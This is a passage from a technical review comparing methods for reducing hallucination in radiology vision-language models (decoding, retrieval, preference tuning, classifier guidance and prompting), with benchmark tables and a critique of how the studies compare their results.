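*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the toolkit that produced CCD's scores, gives another reason for caution. It uses Kendall's τ to compare the toolkit's metrics with radiologists' counts of significant errors in 624 candidate reports. A useful metric should have a negative τ, since better reports have fewer errors. CheXbert's τ was 0.07, which is small but statistically significant in the wrong direction, and RadGraph-F1's was −0.01, not distinguishable from zero. GREEN did best, at −0.18. These figures compare reports on different patients, so they are only a rough guide,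 but they do not support treating a rise in CheXbert F1 as a fall in errors.

### Other classifiers and CT scans

Adding more classifiers is one response to the limit of 14 findings. Zhang and colleagues added one for the X-ray view in October 2025, and the current code also has a detector for 13 types of medical device. These additions could reduce invented side views or misidentified tubes, but the team has not published results that isolate their effect.

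*LEAD* (2026) uses disease classifiers earlier than CCD, which changes the scores only after the language model has computed them. LEAD feeds the classifiers' information into every layer of the decoder, and each layer can select what is relevant to the token being generated. In principle, this could avoid CCD's problem of promoting a word without regard to its context. But LEAD requires new components inside the model, so it is harder to add to an existing system.

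For 3D CT scans, *Decompose and Describe* (2026) compares an outside classifier with the model's own diagnosis. Its model, DeCAD, writes a diagnostic assessment, then a report based on the scan and that assessment. In the other version, a classifier supplies the diagnoses as text. On the CT-RATE dataset, F1 averaged over the diagnoses was 52.1% with DeCAD's own assessment and 50.7% with the classifier.

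The comparison may somewhat understate what a classifier can add. The classifier used DeCAD's own image encoder, so it could not provide an independent reading of the scan. The report model also trained with correct labels in its prompt but received the classifier's imperfect predictions during testing, so it may have learned to rely too heavily on the labels in its prompt. Even so, the result suggests that a model trained to diagnose before it writes may not need a separate classifier. *SelfCue* (2026), which cites CCD, also aims to draw out what a CT report model "already knows".

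## Can prompting or a stronger general model do the job?

Better prompting reduces some hallucinations, but most of the strong evidence comes from medical questions without images. The best general models have become much better at diagnosing difficult scans. They still give many wrong answers with high confidence, and models trained for radiology seem to remain better at writing chest X-ray reports.

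Contrastive decoding and CCD need the model's logits, and companies that sell access to large general models rarely provide these in full. Prompting needs only the model's written replies, so a hospital can use it with almost any model.

### How prompting is meant to reduce hallucination

Clinical context, such as the patient's age, symptoms and reason for the scan, helps a model judge which diseases are likely. Suppose a faint opacity is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If 5% of similar patients have pneumonia, the opacity raises the probability to about 17%. If a fever and cough put the starting probability at 40%, the same opacity raises it to about 73%. The difference comes entirely from the text, so a more accurate diagnosis after adding context does not show that the model read the image better.

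Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps become part of the model's input, so the answer can build on them. For an X-ray, the prompt might ask which organs are visible, then how large they are, then where any abnormality is, and finally what the diagnosis is. But reasoning cannot recover a small nodule that the image encoder failed to capture.

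In self-checking, the model is given its own draft and asked to find and correct errors. This can catch contradictions in the text, such as describing the heart as both normal and enlarged. It is less likely to catch a misread image, because the same model reads the same image again.

Repeated sampling runs one prompt several times with some randomness and takes the most common answer. For a yes-or-no question, if each of three answers has an independent probability p of being correct, the majority is correct with probability

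p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each answer has a probability p of being correct, the majority of three independent answers is correct with probability 0.78 when p = 0.7, but 0.22 when p = 0.3. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong.

### Does clinical context help?

Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, 2026) tested seven models at a German university hospital. The models included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and LLaVA-Med-1.5. Each model diagnosed 180 images, divided equally between X-rays, CT and MRI, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Two radiologists checked the 2,520 responses for findings that were absent from the image and for misidentified scan types or body parts.

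| Responses (1,260 in each column) | Image only | With clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 134 (10.6%) | 302 (24.0%) |
| Any hallucination | 1,026 (81.4%) | 849 (67.4%) |
| Misidentified scan type or body part | 86 (6.8%) | 31 (2.5%) |

Overall, 74.4% of responses contained a hallucination. The paper reports a rate of 83.5% for responses without context, but its count of 1,026 out of 1,260 works out to 81.4%, which is also consistent with the overall figure. The 83.5% may include responses whose only error was misidentifying the scan, which the count seems to leave out.

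Much of the improvement may come from the models guessing the diagnosis from the text. With context, correct diagnoses rose by 168 and responses with a hallucination fell by 177. A model that correctly guesses a bowel obstruction from the symptoms can list the usual signs of one, and many of them will be in the image. Von der Stück and colleagues do not show whether the same responses account for both changes, but they found that the models often based their reasoning on the symptoms and not on the image. Context also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

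The prompt with context also named the type of scan, which probably explains part of the fall in misidentifications. It asked which imaging finding had led to the diagnosis, while the other prompt asked only for the diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they added report sections to LLaVA-Med's prompt. The last column below shows the average of the separate CheXbert F1 scores for five common findings.

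| Section added to the prompt | RadGraph-F1 | RaTEScore | CheXbert F1, average of five findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.59 | 43.9 | 23.8 |
| Indication (reason for the scan) | 7.01 | 43.3 | 23.6 |
| History | 7.53 | 43.7 | 23.3 |
| Technique | 7.35 | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Comparison | 5.88 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| All of them | 5.80 | 41.9 | 21.1 |

Every section lowered all three scores, but by very different amounts. The indication and history, which are closest to the context in the German study, had little overall effect. They shifted the model's attention between findings, which improved agreement on an enlarged heart but worsened it on atelectasis and pleural effusion. The comparison section, which refers to scans the model did not receive, lowered the scores most.

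Both studies tested LLaVA-Med-1.5, so a difference in model strength cannot fully explain why they disagree. In the German study, context significantly improved the diagnoses of six of the seven models, including LLaVA-Med-1.5 but not the original LLaVA.

The difference in tasks is probably more important. A patient's symptoms can point to one main diagnosis, but a report also has to cover findings unrelated to those symptoms. The scores also measure different things. The German radiologists checked findings against the image to identify invented ones, while RadGraph-F1 and CheXbert F1 use the written report as the reference and combine false findings and omissions in one score.

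Text-only experiments also suggest that the relevance of context matters more than its amount. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Adding a short explanation written by a clinician raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. It also cut high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly cause serious harm or delay, from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so these gains are an upper limit. Adding one distracting sentence to each explanation raised high-risk errors to 3.5%.

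Even accurate context can do harm if it is irrelevant. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models answered questions about written radiology reports. Adding the patient's age, gender, race and insurance raised the odds of a clinical failure by about 11%, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

The main evidence is *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which compared general and medical models. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of hallucination-free answers rose from 87.6% to over 97%, eliminating about three-quarters of its hallucinated answers. Google's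 medical model MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

These results come from Med-HALT, a benchmark of text questions without images. Three of its tests measure reasoning. The model has to judge whether a suggested answer is right, recognise that none of the listed answers is correct, or notice that a question is nonsense. The other four measure memory, for example by asking for the title of a research article given its number in the PubMed database. How well a model remembers article titles is very weak evidence of whether it will report a pleural effusion that isn't there.

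Kim and colleagues also had doctors check model responses to published case reports, but the models' tasks were to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. None of this tests whether reasoning helps a model describe a scan.

The gap between general and medical models does not show that medical training causes hallucination. An earlier version of the paper tested medical models such as PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B, which are much older and weaker than the general models they were compared with. A fairer test would compare each medical model with the general model it was built from.

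With images, a long chain of reasoning could even make matters worse. In the photo descriptions that Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied, the image's influence faded as the text went on. If the same happens with an X-ray, the final diagnosis may depend more on what the model has already written than on the X-ray.

### Do self-checking and voting help?

Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which self-checking reduced misclassified disease types by 41% in pediatric oncology cases. The example prompt tells the model to revise its diagnosis in light of a contradictory finding. A person or another program has to supply that finding, so the model's task is easier than discovering its own mistake.

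A model's bias can also make the check fail. LLaVA-Med-7B always answered "Yes" in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, so if a program asked it to confirm each finding in its own draft, it would presumably approve them all.

Wind and colleagues tested voting on eight of their models, usually with 20 answers to each question. Without retrieved text, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. With retrieved text, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 81.2% and high-risk errors fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. Small gains are expected because the most common answer in a large sample is usually the one greedy decoding would pick.

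Voting between three different models did not, on average, beat the best model in the group, even though different models may make different mistakes. All three models chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions, and on 6.5% when they had retrieved text.

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) gives a more extreme example. On one radiology question, 94% of the models chose A when the correct answer was C. After a system searched for evidence and summarised it for them, 82% still chose A.

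Disagreement between samples might give some warning of an error, but a hospital that flagged only inconsistent answers would miss many high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer, with 100% meaning that every sample agreed. Without added text, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

Voting is harder with reports because two drafts rarely match word for word. Zhang and colleagues say voting improves question answering but does not transfer well to reports. A program could instead compare the findings in each draft and keep only those that appear in most drafts. This would probably remove some invented findings, but it would also remove true ones that the model mentions only occasionally.

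### Do larger models make more confident errors?

Yesil wrote in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (December 2026) that larger clinical models, longer context and more computation raise accuracy but also the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The article summarises the study by Wind and colleagues, but their results do not support so broad a claim.

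The table gives the averages for the 34 models. A confident dangerous error is a wrong and clinically risky answer given with at least 80% confidence.

| Text added to the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors | Answers that contradict the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Retrieved text | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
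| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

None of the types of added text raised the average rate of confident dangerous errors above the rate with no added text, and longer context lowered it. Multi-step search comes closest to supporting Yesil's claim, because it was more accurate than ordinary retrieval but made confident dangerous errors more often. Compared with no added text, it increased these errors in 18 models and reduced them in 14.

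The evidence on model size is weaker still. Wind and colleagues call their analysis of it descriptive because the larger and smaller models also differ in training data, design and later tuning. They found that more accurate models tended to be more confident when wrong, with average confidence in wrong answers about 4 points higher for each extra 10 points of accuracy. But more accurate models also give fewer wrong answers, so they don't necessarily make a larger number of confident errors.

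The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that higher accuracy does not guarantee a matching improvement in safety. It leaves open whether this also holds for images and free-text reports.

### How well do current models read radiology images?

The German team ran its tests between December 2024 and March 2025, and general models have improved quickly since then. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) tests them on 50 deliberately difficult cases. In September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, and the best model about 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainee radiologists, a difference of about three cases.

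The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version, which has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists'. But the main score also depends on confidence. A confident correct answer earns 10 points, a confident wrong answer loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, for a maximum of 2,000 points.

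Suppose a model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong. It would score 400. A model that gets 110 right and 10 wrong and answers "I don't know" to the other 80 would score 1,000, despite having fewer correct answers.

On this score, the radiologists reached 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 758. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Newer general models may do better. The results show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often a model will mislead a doctor.

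General models also did better than broad medical ones in other tests. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), which covers neurological scans, Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at diagnosis. The medical models were better at identifying basic details of the scan than at diagnosing disease.

Models built for one radiology task are harder for general models to beat. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 scored roughly 10 to 40 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on tests with images. On mammograms, GPT-5 was still well behind specialised systems such as Mammo-CLIP, which classified cancers with 82.3% accuracy on one dataset, although the test conditions differed. GPT-5 also did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini on several image datasets, including VQA-RAD.

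The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a harder test, based on the UK exam for radiologists. None of the general models or MedGemma versions passed any of 70 mock papers in the exam's older rapid-reading format. About half the X-rays in that format are normal, so a model that invents abnormalities will lose many marks. The models also failed all 16 papers in the newer format, which has 25 abnormal X-rays per paper. The report comes from the developer of a competing radiology model, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

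General models can also fail on difficult cases outside radiology. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of 32 unusual patient cases from October 2026, seven systems each passed between 15.6% and 25.0% of the cases. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five (15.6%). The researchers chose the cases to be difficult, so these rates do not apply to routine work.

### Do stronger models remove the need for the other routes?

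For diagnosing difficult cases, a strong general model is now a better starting point than a small medical model such as LLaVA-Med. Many experiments on reducing hallucination are therefore less relevant, because a method that adds a few points to LLaVA-Med's low scores may not improve a model that already scores much higher.

The case for specialised training is stronger for report writing. In the radiologists' review by Liu and colleagues, the specialised UniRG-CXR made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5. Stronger general models have appeared since. A similar review of their reports would be more informative than another diagnosis test, because a model can identify the right disease and still report other findings that aren't in the image.

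The choice of model also limits which remedies a hospital can use. With a commercial model, it can add context, retrieve similar cases or take a vote, but it usually cannot apply contrastive decoding. It may also have to send patients' images to an outside company.

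## Which route does best on the same test?

In the main experiment that compares decoding with retrieval, the most accurate systems used retrieval, but they also had extra training that the decoding methods did not. In report writing, two models trained on chest X-ray reports did better without help than a general biomedical model guided by a disease classifier. No experiment covers all four routes, and few count false findings separately.

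### Decoding against retrieval

Xia and colleagues compared MMed-RAG, which combines retrieval with preference tuning, against three other retrieval systems and five decoding methods, all using LLaVA-Med-1.5. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) added their own system, MCRAG, to this comparison in *Making Medical Vision-Language Models Think Causally Across Modalities*. They copied the other methods' scores from the MMed-RAG paper, so their table is not independent evidence about those methods.

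The question columns show accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and the report columns show BLEU, a measure of word overlap.

| Method | Route | IU-Xray, questions | MIMIC-CXR, questions | Eye images, questions | IU-Xray, reports | MIMIC-CXR, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | None | 75.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| Greedy | Decoding | 76.9 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| Beam search | Decoding | 76.9 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
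| DoLa | Decoding | 78.0 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| OPERA | Decoding | 70.6 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| VCD | Decoding | 69.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| MedDr | Retrieval | 83.3 | 55.2 | 70.2 | 12.4 | 18.6 |
| FactMM-RAG | Retrieval | 84.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| RULE | Retrieval and preference tuning | 87.8 | 83.9 | 87.1 | 27.5 | 18.6 |
| MMed-RAG | Retrieval and preference tuning | 89.5 | 83.6 | 87.9 | 31.4 | 23.3 |
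| MCRAG | Retrieval and preference tuning | 90.1 | 84.9 | – | 35.0 | 25.8 |

OPERA and VCD did worse than greedy decoding in every column. Retrieval without preference tuning helped on IU-Xray questions but not on MIMIC-CXR questions, where FactMM-RAG scored slightly below greedy decoding and MedDr scored 23 points below it. Only the systems with preference tuning beat all the decoding methods on all three sets of questions, but MMed-RAG beat ordinary beam search by only 2 points on MIMIC-CXR.

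The baseline score exaggerates some of the gains. MMed-RAG raised accuracy on eye images by 24.9 points over the LLaVA-Med-1.5 baseline, but greedy decoding alone raised it by 19.5 points. If MMed-RAG also used greedy decoding, most of that gain may not come from retrieval.

The retrieval systems had other advantages. They retrieved reports from the training portion of the same dataset, which for MIMIC-CXR came from the same hospital as the test cases. MMed-RAG's preference tuning also used correct answers from these datasets, while the decoding methods received no examples. Xia and colleagues say they tuned all settings by cross-validation, but it is unclear whether this included those of the competing methods.

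On IU-Xray questions, MMed-RAG's specialised retriever scored 84.8% without preference tuning, compared with 78.0% for the decoding method DoLa. Adding preference tuning raised MMed-RAG's score to 89.5%. However, two of the three alternative retrievers that Xia and colleagues tried did worse than DoLa, so retrieval's advantage depends heavily on the quality of the search.

For report generation, retrieval looks better on BLEU than on ROUGE-L, another word-overlap score. On MIMIC-CXR, MMed-RAG scored 12.3 on ROUGE-L, below greedy decoding's 14.3. Neither score can detect the copying from other patients' reports that Idoko and colleagues found.

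### What the causal graph adds

MCRAG tries to retrieve reports that fit the patient's image medically as well as looking similar. It ranks each candidate report by

(1 − α) log p(diagnosis, findings | image) + α × similarity

where α is between 0 and 1. The probability comes from a graph of causal links between image features, findings and diagnoses. If the graph links an image feature to a finding and the finding to a diagnosis, the calculation is

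p(diagnosis, findings | image) = p(findings | image) × p(diagnosis | findings)

Suppose an opacity is 80% likely given the X-ray, and half of patients with such an opacity have pneumonia. A report describing both gets a probability of 0.4. If the opacity is only 10% likely given another X-ray, the probability falls to 0.05, however similar the two images look. A vision-language model proposes links such as the one between opacity and pneumonia, and people remove the implausible ones.

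MCRAG is not a test of retrieval alone, because Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-Med-1.5 with LoRA for 500 epochs (passes through the training data). MCRAG leads MMed-RAG by 0.6 points on IU-Xray questions, which would be about 15 more correct answers on the 2,573 questions that Xia and colleagues list for that dataset.

The ablation is more informative. Without the causal links, accuracy on MIMIC-CXR questions fell from 84.9% to 81.3%, which is about the same as the scores for DoLa and beam search. With links that nobody had checked by hand, it fell to 80.3%. This contradicts the paper's statement that removing causality caused the steepest drop, and suggests that an unchecked graph may be worse than none. The 84.9% is also the best result from three settings for pruning the graph and three for the number of reports to retrieve. If the researchers used the test questions to choose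 these settings, the score is slightly too high.

### Preference tuning against ordinary fine-tuning

The MMedPO paper compares preference tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets, but not with retrieval or decoding. Zhu and colleagues also combined the two methods by fine-tuning LLaVA-Med-1.5 and then applying MMedPO. The gains below are in points over the original model.

| Test | Fine-tuning | MMedPO | Sum of the two gains | Both together |
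|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, open questions | 6.2 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 11.0 |
| SLAKE, closed questions | 4.3 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| VQA-RAD, open questions | 2.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| VQA-RAD, closed questions | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| IU-Xray reports, BLEU | 8.2 | 8.9 | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR reports, BLEU | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

MMedPO beat fine-tuning on every test, but only narrowly on reports. Using both added just 0.5 points to MMedPO's gain on IU-Xray reports, probably because both methods teach the model the dataset's usual phrasing. On open VQA-RAD questions, fine-tuning before MMedPO gave worse results than MMedPO alone.

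Ordinary fine-tuning also had a higher BLEU score than the paper's six other preference methods on both report datasets. Some of these methods beat it on SLAKE questions, so preference tuning may help more with short answers than with reports. The MIMIC-CXR result is less certain because that test had only 200 reports.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*. They used 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data for both ordinary fine-tuning and nine preference methods. They split 1,031 MIMIC-CXR reports into short clinical statements, and a language model compared the generated reports with those statements. Completeness is the share of statements that the generated report supports, and contradiction is the share that it contradicts.

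| Version | Correct answers to questions | Completeness of reports | Contradiction in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, before tuning | 38.7 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned | 41.0 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-Med, nine preference methods | 39.0–42.0 | 10.8–18.3 | 11.0–13.6 |
| LLaVA-Med, MMedPO | 40.1 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, before tuning | 49.1 | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, fine-tuned | 51.9 | 21.9 | 22.8 |
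| HuatuoGPT-Vision, nine preference methods | 49.6–53.2 | 21.5–22.8 | 21.6–25.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, MMedPO | 51.8 | 22.1 | 22.8 |

All the preference methods improved question answering, but most did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Reports from LLaVA-Med often got worse. Eight of the nine methods increased contradictions and seven reduced completeness, with MMedPO doing both.

The training data may explain why MMedPO did so much better in its developers' tests. Zhu and colleagues trained it on reports from the same datasets they used for testing, while Kim and colleagues trained it on general medical instructions. Much of the published gain on reports may therefore come from learning each dataset's style.

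The contradiction score probably misses many hallucinations, because an invented finding contradicts nothing if the reference report does not discuss it. Kim and colleagues therefore also had experts examine some of the outputs. LLaVA-Med misread the image in 97.5% of its reports before tuning. For image captions, one preference method reduced severe misreadings from 82.5% to 50% but raised minor ones from 7.5% to about 30%. (The paper's introduction also gives the starting rate of severe misreadings as 90%.)

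They then built preference pairs around four common kinds of misreading, changing key words in the text and finding a similar image that matched the changed version. This raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions to about 45.6%, 3.6 points above the best of the nine methods. The choice of model mattered more than the tuning method on these questions. HuatuoGPT-Vision reached 49.1% before any tuning, and the general model GPT-4.1 reached 58.1%.

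But choosing a general model does not always help. On Xia and colleagues' IU-Xray questions, GPT-4o scored 63.3% and the original LLaVA-Med-1.5 scored 75.5%. Both general models are now old, so neither result shows how current models would rank.

Newer work still mostly compares methods within one route. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, edit only the clinically important phrases in a model's own output, so the preferred and rejected versions are almost identical in style. Their method, FIRE-MPO, beat standard DPO and several more detailed preference methods on two models. This comparison helps developers choose a form of preference tuning, but it doesn't help them decide between preference tuning and retrieval.

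### Classifier guidance against a trained report model

Zhang and colleagues did not compare Clinical Contrastive Decoding (CCD), their classifier-guided method, with retraining or retrieval, so its claimed advantage over them is unmeasured. They also ran the competing training-free methods at their published settings, most of which came from work on photographs.

One of their tables still gives an indirect comparison with retraining, because it includes models that other teams had trained to write chest X-ray reports. The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR with greedy decoding and with CCD.

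| Model | Five-finding CheXbert F1, greedy | With CCD | 14-category CheXbert F1, greedy | With CCD | RaTEScore, greedy | With CCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 25.78 | 42.30 | 21.89 | 33.14 | 43.91 | 46.05 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.21 | 58.22 | 54.48 | 54.63 | 53.97 | 55.70 |
| Libra | 59.46 | 60.02 | 51.76 | 52.78 | 53.13 | 55.30 |
| MAIRA-2 | 16.14 | 27.05 | 10.57 | 16.02 | 50.82 | 53.32 |

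Without guidance, LLaVA-Rad and Libra both beat guided LLaVA-Med on all three scores. MAIRA-2 is also a trained report model, but its unusually low baseline in these tests is weak evidence about retraining.

Guidance closed about half the gap between LLaVA-Med and unguided LLaVA-Rad on five-finding F1, 35% on 14-category F1, 21% on RaTEScore and only 3% on RadGraph-F1. On that last metric, LLaVA-Med rose from 7.6 to 8.1, while LLaVA-Rad scored 22.4. The classifier seems to help LLaVA-Med name the right diseases without helping much with the rest of the report.

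CCD raised five-finding F1 by 0.01 points for LLaVA-Rad and 0.56 points for Libra, gains too small to distinguish from chance on a test of this size. These models may already detect most of what the classifier can. But CCD raised their RaTEScore by about 2 points and Libra's RadGraph-F1 from 20.5 to 22.7, so guidance may improve other parts of their reports.

Other decoding methods show a similar pattern on CheXagent, which was also trained on MIMIC-CXR. VGS-Decoding barely changed CheXagent's score on chest X-ray questions, and Kolli and colleagues found that OPERA lowered it by 5.0 points.

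### How much of the lead comes from training on MIMIC-CXR?

LLaVA-Rad and Libra were trained to write reports using MIMIC-CXR, the same source as the test, so their training data included thousands of reports with that hospital's phrasing and mix of diseases. LLaVA-Med was trained mainly on images and text from research articles. The 32-point gap in five-finding F1 between LLaVA-Rad and LLaVA-Med therefore combines the benefit of training on report writing with the benefit of training on data from the test hospital.

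Cleaning the reports added only 1.6 points to LLaVA-Rad's pooled CheXbert F1, so most of the gap must come from other parts of the training or from the image encoder.

Familiarity with one hospital probably doesn't fully explain the result, since unguided LLaVA-Rad also beat guided LLaVA-Med on IU-Xray, 42.1 to 18.8. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR reports and compare it with the original model guided by CCD. Training CCD's classifier on the same X-rays would prevent either route from having a data advantage.

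### Do the gains add up?

The gains from two methods should add up if the methods correct different errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and each method alone removes 40. If both remove the same 40, using both is no better than using one. If each removes errors independently of the other, together they remove about 64, and if they have no errors in common, 80. The combination can also do worse than either method alone if one interferes with the other.

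Retrieval and preference tuning seem to work well together. On IU-Xray questions, the error rate fell from 23.1% with greedy decoding to 15.2% with MMed-RAG's retriever, and to 10.5% when preference tuning was added. But Xia and colleagues did not test preference tuning without retrieval on the same questions, so we can't tell whether the combination does better than tuning alone.

They also added a language model that filters the retrieved reports. This raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.4% before preference tuning and from 89.5% to 89.9% after it. The filter and the tuning both help the model ignore misleading text, so the filter helps less after tuning.

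The tuning gave less clear results on specialised models. It raised RadFM's accuracy on IU-Xray questions from 26.7% to 48.4%. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50%, so RadFM may often have failed to give a usable answer before tuning, and some of the gain may come from learning the expected format.

Combining training with decoding has given mixed results. CCD added almost nothing to the five-finding scores of LLaVA-Rad and Libra. On one of Liang and colleagues' three datasets, marking the relevant region of the image helped more after fine-tuning than before. The marked region gave the model new information about where to look, while CCD's classifier may mostly repeat what a trained report model already detects.

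Some developers now design training and decoding together. *CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) combines contrastive decoding with separate parameters for each category of a structured chest X-ray report. A simpler combination to test would use CCD's classifier to supply the disease labels for Idoko and colleagues' filter on retrieved reports.

### What a fair comparison would look like

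Scores from separate papers cannot show which route is best. MMedPO and MMed-RAG share several authors and start from the same model, but they report different BLEU scores for that model on IU-Xray reports before either method is applied, 14.6 and 9.6 respectively. With starting scores this far apart, MMedPO's final 23.5 cannot be reliably compared with MMed-RAG's 31.4.

A fair comparison would start every route from the same model and the same collection of, say, 10,000 X-rays and reports. Each route would use the collection in its own way and have a control to show why it worked.

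| Route | Use of the shared collection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on curated reports | Fine-tune on cleaned reports | Fine-tune on the same reports before cleaning |
| Preference tuning | Build pairs of preferred and rejected reports | Fine-tune on the preferred reports only |
| Retrieval | Search it for similar cases | Retrieve cases at random |
| Classifier guidance | Train the classifier | Use another patient's classifier scores |
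| Contrastive decoding | Choose the settings | Replace the correction with random noise of the same size |

Every route should get the same number of attempts to find good settings, using patients who are not in the final test. The baseline and every route that does not change decoding should use greedy decoding. Researchers should also repeat the experiment on a model already trained to write reports, because the results for LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-Rad differ so much.

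An experiment needs four versions of the model to test whether the gains from two routes add together: one with neither route, one with each route alone, and one with both. MMedPO's comparison with fine-tuning includes all four. The comparison between retrieval and preference tuning lacks the version with preference tuning alone.

Radiologists who don't know which method produced each report should check it against the X-ray and count false findings and omissions separately. Where possible, researchers should adjust the methods so that each finds the same share of true abnormalities before comparing their false findings. Otherwise, a method could score better just by making the model report fewer findings.

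The test also needs enough patients. Suppose 30% of reports contain a false finding and a method reduces this to 20%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 290 reports per method if each method were tested on different patients. Testing every method on the same patients would usually take fewer. CheXpert Plus, with 72 test cases, is probably too small to detect even that improvement.

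## Which route holds up when the hospital, task or benchmark changes?

No route holds up under every kind of change. Training-free methods are the easiest to move because they require no retraining, but their benefits can disappear or reverse when the task changes. Models trained to write chest X-ray reports lose accuracy at new hospitals but still do much better there than a general medical model guided by a disease classifier. There is much less evidence about how well retrieval and preference tuning transfer.

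### What would each route have to update?

A new hospital may have different patients, scanners and reporting habits. A new type of image, such as a CT scan or a photograph of the retina, is a bigger change because the image encoder may not have been trained on such images. The task can also change, for example from answering questions to writing reports.

| Route | New hospital | New type of image | New task |
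|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Possibly nothing, or some fine-tuning on local reports | Images with reports, and often a new encoder | Examples of the new task |
| Preference tuning | Possibly nothing, or pairs in the local reporting style | New pairs, and a model that can read the images | Pairs of answers in the new format |
| Retrieval | Local cases in the store | A new store, and usually a new retriever | Different documents, such as textbooks for questions of knowledge |
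| Contrastive decoding | A check of the settings | A check of the settings and of the way the image is altered | New settings |
| Classifier guidance | A check of the classifier's accuracy | A classifier for that type of image | Labels that fit the new questions |

A new scoring method can change which system appears best, even if the systems stay the same. A different mix of patients can also change a score. Suppose a model detects 80% of true findings and reports a false one in 10% of the patients who lack it. If half the patients have the finding, the model's F1 is 0.84. If only 5% have it, F1 falls to 0.43, even with the same error rates. A lower F1 at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model reads images less well there.

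### Do trained report models work at other hospitals?

Zhang and colleagues ran LLaVA-Rad and Libra on three datasets while testing Clinical Contrastive Decoding (CCD), their classifier-guided method. Both models were trained to write reports using those in MIMIC-CXR, one of the three datasets, so their results on the other two show how well that training transfers. The table compares unguided LLaVA-Rad and Libra with CCD-guided LLaVA-Med.

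| Model | Score | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray | CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | CheXbert F1, five findings | 58.2 | 42.1 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-Rad | RadGraph-F1 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 17.1 |
| Libra | CheXbert F1, five findings | 59.5 | 43.9 | 45.7 |
| Libra | RadGraph-F1 | 20.5 | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-Med with CCD | CheXbert F1, five findings | 42.3 | 18.8 | 29.8 |
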